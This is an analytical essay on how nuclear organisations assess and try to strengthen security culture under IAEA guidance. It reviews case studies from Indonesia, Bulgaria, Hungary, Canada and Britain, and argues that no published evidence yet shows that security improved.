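Much of the evidence is self-reported. For example, one statement in the sample survey is that the respondent "can provide examples" of how managers observe people's work, but respondents can agree without giving any. Interviewers can ask for the examples, but they speak to only a small share of staff.

Self-report is least useful for finding an insider. An employee planning a theft can decline to take part or give model answers. The assessment may show whether colleagues would notice and report unusual behavior, which is valuable, but an organization should not treat a good result as evidence that it has no insiders.

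The assessors are another source of error. The IAEA expects staff on the team to have at least some biases because they belong to the organization they are judging. They also know its history and have a stake in improving it. Outside specialists or the regulator can check their findings, but the IAEA expects most organizations to prefer self-assessment because security information is confidential.

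Even unbiased assessors would have to infer the attitudes behind the indicators, and more than one explanation may fit the same answers. The IAEA's advice on analysis sets a low standard, since a team may confirm any explanation that fits the available evidence and seems reasonable. A stricter team would ask what it should find if its preferred explanation were wrong. For instance, if senior managers' conduct caused the split in the case study, staff who see those managers bypass the access checks should be more critical of security's status than staff who rarely see them.

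The IAEA seems aware that the numbers can be misleading, since it warns against quantifying precisely how far an organization meets the indicators and lets the team change a theme's colour after considering the other evidence. A theme that was green in the survey may be red in the final report. Allowing such changes makes the result more sensible but more dependent on the team's judgement, so a change of colour from one assessment to the next may partly reflect a change of assessors.

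### From assessment to action

The IAEA wanted to keep self-assessment separate from the action plan that follows it, and in 2017 it left the plan to senior managers and to later guidance. *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* provided that guidance in 2021, using the results of a self-assessment as the starting point for an improvement programme.

An organization may appoint a nuclear security culture coordinator to run the programme. The coordinator should have enough authority to initiate changes and should report regularly to the head of the organization. The state may also set up a group of regulators, operators, psychologists and other specialists to develop a national strategy and support the coordinators.

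After the first assessment, the coordinator asks what the main concerns are, what new way of working the organization needs, and which existing strengths it can build on. The coordinator then drafts a plan that states who will carry out each action, by when, with what resources and what expected result. The head of the organization reviews and approves the plan. The coordinator explains it to staff, tracks progress, reviews the results and revises the plan, which then goes back to the head for approval.

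Under the 2021 guidance, the coordinator should also lead later self-assessments to evaluate the programme. That weakens the separation the IAEA wanted in 2017, because the person who designed the programme now helps to judge whether it worked. An outside assessor would be useful here. The IAEA notes that outsiders can often detect strengths and weaknesses more readily, but it presents independent assessment as an optional complement to self-assessment.

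Most of the 2021 guidance consists of tables that match indicators with activities. One indicator is that security is a clearly recognized value, the statement that divided staff in the 2017 case study. To strengthen it, the IAEA suggests that managers compare the security budget with what the security staff requested, regularly walk around the site to ask people how they value security, and follow all the procedures themselves. The last suggestion would probably matter most for the organization in the case study.

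An organization can also help employees with personal problems through an assistance programme, which can offer counselling, childcare, loans or addiction treatment. The IAEA sees this as a security matter because it thinks untreated stress could lead to malicious behaviour. An employee with heavy debts, for example, may be able to get help before an outsider offers money for a favour. As with screening, though, fear of losing site access could keep people from asking for help.

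The IAEA also describes how a site might deal with a specific problem. Managers discover that people sometimes prop open an emergency exit to take smoking breaks or move equipment. The door leads to a vital area, a part of the site where sabotage could have serious consequences. Guards ignore the door alarm because they know authorized people are working nearby. An insider could use the door to get around the access controls, and an outsider could walk in.

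The managers require guards to investigate every unexpected alarm from the area and to stand at the door whenever people open it for non-emergency use. They also post a notice telling people to contact security first, and they brief all staff on the danger. Later evaluations find no further misuse. The IAEA presents this as an example of a strong culture, although the guards had been ignoring an alarm until the managers intervened. The measures change what people do at the door, but the guards may still believe that most alarms are harmless, and the measures don't give the smokers another place to go.

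The door example has a clear measure of success, which is whether people still misuse the door. The IAEA's sample action plan has weaker measures. The plan consists of a five-day course for managers, five posters and a two-hour training session for all staff, and one of its aims is for staff to follow all security procedures willingly. But the IAEA measures success by counting training attendance, poster ideas and staff suggestions, and by collecting feedback. A site could do well on every measure while people kept propping doors open. The IAEA tells coordinators to document each activity's effect on security, but its sample plan does not show how.

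The IAEA also describes three stages in which a security culture can develop. In the first, people treat security as a matter of obeying rules. In the second, the organization adopts security as its own goal, and in the third, everyone tries to improve it continually. Managers in the second stage respond to mistakes with more controls, procedures and retraining, and do not understand why these do not bring the improvement they expected. The measures at the emergency exit and the courses in the sample plan fit this description fairly well. The IAEA adds that an organization can show signs of several stages at once, and that strict compliance with rules is sometimes essential, for example in an emergency.

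## What happened when nuclear sites applied the guidance, and did security improve?

Sites began assessing their security cultures while the IAEA was still drafting its method. Indonesia's National Nuclear Energy Agency (BATAN), which ran three research reactors, went first in 2012. IAEA missions had advised the country in 2001 and 2007 to improve its security culture (Khairul, 2024, *Initiating NSC-Self-Assessments in Indonesia*). BATAN had been promoting security culture to its staff since 2010. The IAEA used the trial to test its draft, and the University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security (CITS) provided experts.

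### Indonesia's research reactors

BATAN's managers wanted to know how well employees followed procedures, because they had had trouble putting the rules into practice. Khripunov, Kutchesfahani and Khairul (2016) report in *Security Culture and its Self-Assessment as Supplementary Tools for Nuclear Security Training* that the assessment team surveyed 624 of the 1,035 employees at the three reactors and interviewed 128.

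Managers were worried about how well people followed procedures. The survey suggested that people followed them well, but the interviews revealed problems that the survey alone would have missed. *Nuclear Security Culture and BATAN's Assessment* (Antariksawan, 2016) lists among the problems that only security staff had access to the written security procedures, that people did not understand well why badges mattered, and that staff outside security generally did not apply their introductory security training. Employees who had never seen the security procedures could hardly know whether they followed them, and may have had other work procedures in mind when they answered the survey.

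In 2015 BATAN assessed its largest reactor, a fuel technology centre and a radioactive waste centre, all at its Serpong site. This time the team used all four of the IAEA's methods. *Conducting Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessments in Nuclear Research Facilities* (Antariksawan, Khairul and colleagues, 2018) reports a mean survey score of 5.25 out of 7. Of the 12 characteristics surveyed, 11 were rated green and one, motivation, was rated yellow at 4.60. The team had chosen the 12 partly because they were fairly easy to assess with a questionnaire, so the mean does not describe the whole culture.

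Most interviewees thought there was no clear system for rewarding good security work. About 18 per cent of respondents disagreed that their superior set aside time to guide them on security. Antariksawan and colleagues suggest that Indonesian traditions of paternalistic leadership may have raised people's expectations of their managers. But they also cite a South Korean survey of 858 nuclear power plant staff, which used a different questionnaire and found similar discontent with managers, so the cause is probably not unique to Indonesia.

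The team also watched a joint emergency exercise in November 2015. Khairul reports that the use of authority still seemed weak, including in coordination between work units, although the survey had rated "use of authority" green. One exercise is limited evidence, and the team concluded that it should have observed people for longer, but the mismatch between the exercise and the survey is a reason not to rely on the survey score.

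Researchers and administrative staff, who made up 198 of the 277 respondents, generally gave lower scores than managers or security staff. Some thought security was only the guards' job, and many had never received any information about nuclear security. Antariksawan and colleagues therefore recommend telling them more about it, which seems sensible. However, managers and guards were partly rating their own work, which may have raised their scores.

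It is hard to tell whether the culture improved between the two assessments, because only the Serpong reactor took part in both and the team had rewritten the survey statements. Antariksawan wrote, based on preliminary results, that some weaknesses had already improved and that staff could now easily raise security matters with leaders. But the unclear reward system, the weakness that both assessments describe in similar terms, remained.

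In 2018 BATAN assessed facilities that use radioactive sources, and in 2019 it assessed its Bandung reactor again. During the pandemic it used only an online survey. The 2019 Bandung assessment could have allowed a proper comparison with 2012, but Khairul does not report its scores.

### Power plants in Bulgaria, Hungary and Canada

Bulgaria's Kozloduy nuclear power plant also tried the draft method. The team concluded that the assessment itself improved security, and the team's head called the assessment "an excellent addition to the regular security training". The plant's managers drew up an action plan and decided to repeat the assessment every two years, according to the IAEA article *Security Culture: One for All, and All for One*.

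Employees may well learn something about security from an assessment, since they have to think about what good practice looks like. But this makes later scores harder to interpret, because employees who have learned from one survey which answers the organization wants may give better answers in the next, whether or not they behave differently.

The Paks plant in Hungary had a similar problem in 2015. Just before its survey, it ran a campaign that told staff to comply with regulations, report possible incidents and treat security as everyone's responsibility. The survey then asked about adherence to procedures, vigilance and personal accountability. *Combined Nuclear Security and Safety Culture Self-assessments in NPPS* (Solymosi, Horváth and Brissette, 2017) reports that the survey's 18 security questions covered the five personnel behaviours and information security. The topics did not include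 leadership, where BATAN had found its main weakness.

Bruce Power in Ontario asked 20 security questions in 2016, on topics including leadership, trust, the insider threat and relations between security staff and everyone else. It also surveyed contractors, whom Paks had left out. Both plants assessed safety and security together but separated the questions. Paks did this to keep its safety results comparable with surveys going back to 2004, and Bruce Power did it because it was concerned about sensitive security information.

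| Site | Year | Survey | Interviews and focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATAN, three reactors | 2012–13 | 624 of 1,035 employees | 128 interviews |
| Kozloduy | 2013 or 2014 (sources differ) | Forms to 600 employees, about 15% | 20 interviews |
| BATAN, Serpong | 2015 | 277 of 527 employees | 43 interviews |
| Paks | 2015 | All employees invited | 4 focus groups |
| Bruce Power | 2016 | About 2,500 of 4,500 people | About 300 interviews, 10 focus groups |

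Solymosi and colleagues describe how the two plants carried out their assessments but do not give the scores. They advise sites to wait at least two years before repeating an assessment because culture cannot change faster than that. They also advise sites to always follow up on the response.

Paks surveyed its staff again in 2017 and 2019. However, in their Hungarian history of safety and security culture assessments, *A nukleáris biztonsági kultúra és a nukleáris védettségi kultúra történeti áttekintése*, Solymosi, Solymosi and Vass (2020) discuss only how the plant evaluated safety culture in those years. The plant had also switched to a different list of safety characteristics, which makes even the safety results harder to compare.

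Comparing sites is also difficult. In 2015 Máté Solymosi ran a combined survey at Hungary's radioactive waste company, and he later compared its results with those from Paks. In *New methods to assess and enhance nuclear safety and security culture* (2018), Solymosi argues that average scores can hide strengths and weaknesses when the averages are close together or when one organization scores much higher overall. He therefore ranks the characteristics within each organization and compares the ranks.

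Ranking each site's averages can show that vigilance is relatively weak at one site and relatively strong at another. But a site with averages of 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0 would get the same ranks as one with 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0, even though the second site would have serious problems. Ranking also makes tiny differences look as important as large ones.

### Results that stay secret

The Hungarian company Gamma, which uses radioactive material, took part in a trial in 2015. Csurgai, Solymosi and colleagues wanted the trial to test both the IAEA's draft guidance and the company's security culture. In *Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessment in a Radioactive Material Associated Facility* (2015), they could publish their conclusions about the method, but not the staff's answers or the direct results.

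In 2016 a sealed radioactive source at Gamma began to leak. The following year Solymosi held a half-day session on safety and security culture for 15 people, only some of whom worked permanently in the laboratory. The results of the 2015 assessment are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it had found a related weakness. Even if it had, a leak is a safety incident and would be weak evidence about protection against theft.

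A small staff, as well as secrecy, can make a site like this hard to assess. Solymosi (2017), in *Assessing and Enhancing Nuclear Safety and Security Culture for Small Facilities*, argues that assessors may have to give up some anonymity at such sites. He would also accept less repeatability, since an assessment of only ten or twenty people is very hard to repeat exactly. Interviews may still help a small site find problems, but they will not produce a reliable trend.

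### What British staff thought of the threat

Christopher Hobbs and Matthew Moran studied security culture at British nuclear organizations in 2017 and 2018. They interviewed 43 people at organizations under the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, including staff at power plants, waste repositories and sites with the most sensitive nuclear material. Employees in technical, operational and managerial jobs had a far more abstract idea of the threat, especially from insiders, than security staff did, according to Alvira (2022), in *Re-emphasizing the Human Factor in Nuclear Security*.

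The finding matters because the IAEA model depends on staff believing that a credible threat exists. An engineer could sincerely agree with this in a survey without being able to say what an insider at the site might do, and so might not recognize a warning sign.

Part of the reason may be that safety incidents receive more publicity than malicious acts and so have more influence on what people believe, as Horváth, Vass and Solymosi (2016) note in *Fewer can be More*. Mulyana (2015), in *The likelihood of nuclear terrorism in Indonesia*, adds that there are usually too few recorded cases of theft or sabotage to define the threat well. Hobbs and Moran recommend sharing information about security incidents internationally, which would give staff more concrete examples.

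Hobbs and Moran judge the IAEA's assessment methods favourably and want organizations to use all of them. But they argue that international promotion of security culture has outpaced engagement at the working level of industry. They also want managers to give up rigid, top-down approaches and ask employees at every level for ideas. The IAEA already lists staff involvement among its leadership behaviours, but its advice that leaders should instil beliefs could easily encourage a rigid, top-down approach.

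*Nuclear Security Culture: From Theory to Practice* (Hobbs, Salisbury and colleagues, King's College London, 2021) examines a decade of industry programmes, mainly in Britain. It found very few earlier studies of how such programmes overcome difficulties. The successful programmes had support from senior managers, used the overlap with safety culture, tailored training to different occupational groups and benchmarked themselves regularly. This is useful advice, but unsuccessful programmes may have done the same things. To find out, researchers would need to compare successful and unsuccessful programmes, and define success by something other than the programme's own activities.

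### Why nobody can show that security improved

Eighteen years after the 2008 guide, there appears to be no published study comparing security culture scores with incidents or security test results, and no published series of comparable assessments showing that a site's security culture improved. Recent work still relies mostly on reasoning about what ought to help. For example, *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture and Physical Protection in Facilities housing radioactive sources* concludes that the IAEA's guidance can lead to sustained security performance "if properly implemented", a qualification that would make it easy to blame any failure on the implementation.

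It is hard to tell whether security improved, partly because serious incidents are rare. Khripunov and Speicher's *Nuclear Security Culture as a Tool to Address Insider Threat* cites a database of 119 serious nuclear and radiological incidents worldwide from 1960 to 2013, about two a year. Suppose a site with a weak culture had a 1 per cent chance of an incident each year, and a strong culture halved that risk. Researchers who followed 20 sites of each kind for ten years would expect two incidents at the weak sites and one at the strong sites, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

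Researchers could use more frequent events instead, such as failures in unannounced exercises or delays in reporting a broken lock, but sites usually keep this information confidential. Sites also run their own assessments, with different questions and different ways of choosing respondents, so outsiders would struggle to compare the results even if they had them all.

A national regulator would be better placed to do the study. It can see the assessments and the exercise results, and the IAEA says regulators may conduct independent assessments of security culture where appropriate. It could use the same survey at every site and publish only the overall relationship between scores and performance. Britain has done part of this for safety. All 17 organizations that run the country's 35 licensed nuclear sites took part in research, completed in July 2023, to validate a common measure of safety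 culture. A security study of that size would still have a small sample, but it would be more informative than another trial at a single site.

### Culture as a defence against insiders

Supporters of security culture can reply that managers must act before such a study exists. CITS (2023) argues that equipment performs as designed only when its users are skilled, take the threat seriously and are determined to defeat it. Staff therefore need to be watchful out of habit. The broken camera and ignored alarms at Y-12 fit this argument. The argument is plausible enough to justify cheap measures, such as giving all staff the security instructions that apply to them, but it does not establish how much a full culture programme adds.

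Igor Khripunov of CITS makes a more specific case about insiders. At least 20 of the 119 incidents in the database involved an insider. The true number may be higher, because the remaining 99 include cases where nobody knows. Khripunov and Speicher pick out six of the IAEA's characteristics that bear on the problem:

- **Checks on trustworthiness** may identify people with a motive, such as debt or a desire for revenge.
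- **The work environment** affects how many employees develop a grievance in the first place.
- **Training** teaches staff what suspicious behaviour looks like.
- **Vigilance** makes them more likely to notice and report it.
- **Adherence to procedures** keeps barriers in place.
- **Personal accountability** makes a potential insider more afraid of getting caught.

They propose that sites regularly assess these six characteristics and correct any weaknesses they find. This gives an assessment a clearer purpose than rating the culture as a whole, and sites can test some of the steps. For example, an organization could stage a harmless breach of procedure and see how many people report it.

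Other steps are more doubtful. Khripunov and Speicher suggest that circulating assessment reports throughout an organization may deter insiders, but an insider who read that nobody checks contractors' bags would also learn how to get something in. They also describe a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland, in which thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. A trustworthiness check would probably have found nothing wrong with either manager. Khripunov and Speicher acknowledge that their approach is "far from being perfect" and present it as a supplement to other protections.

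### Incentives, complacency and uneven adoption

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a body in Vienna that promotes good practice, argued in its 2016 guide to security culture that site leaders lack an incentive to improve the culture if they do not understand the threats they face. WINS recommends that governments brief them on those threats. It also recommends that regulators require each site director to sign off on a programme for assessing and strengthening the culture, and to report regularly on its progress. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist on nuclear security, says in *Nuclear Security Culture and Incentives*, a list of his work on the subject, that the guide draws partly on his recommendations.

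Briefings could also reduce complacency. Khripunov and Speicher warn against the "myth of absolute security", the belief that a site is already completely secure. WINS proposes a database of security incidents, including those at non-nuclear sites, so that managers who have seen few incidents themselves can learn from those elsewhere. Dewey, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Reconceptualising Nuclear Security as a Business Enabler*, would appeal more directly to companies' interests by persuading them that good security helps the business. That may work with some boards, but the argument is weaker where a company expects the public to bear most of the cost of an attack.

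Adoption has been uneven, partly because the guidance is voluntary. Antariksawan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that only a few countries or institutions had carried out self-assessments. Indonesia requires nuclear licensees to include the development of security culture in their security management systems, which may help to explain why BATAN has done so many self-assessments. A Malaysian hospital tried the IAEA's draft between 2014 and 2016, and researchers have since studied several more medical sites in the country (Abdul Karim, Omar Baki and colleagues, *Nuclear security culture assessment of medical facilities in Malaysia*, 2024). Britain's regulator, the ONR, advises its inspectors on security culture in *Maintenance of a Robust Security Culture* (2025).

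More regulation would probably lead more sites to assess themselves, but it could also make them do so less honestly. A site director who has to show the regulator progress will want the scores to rise, and can raise them by running a campaign just before the survey or leaving out questions about leadership. Regulators could reduce this temptation by asking what a site found and fixed instead of what it scored. At BATAN, for example, they could check whether staff outside the security department can now read the security procedures they are supposed to follow.
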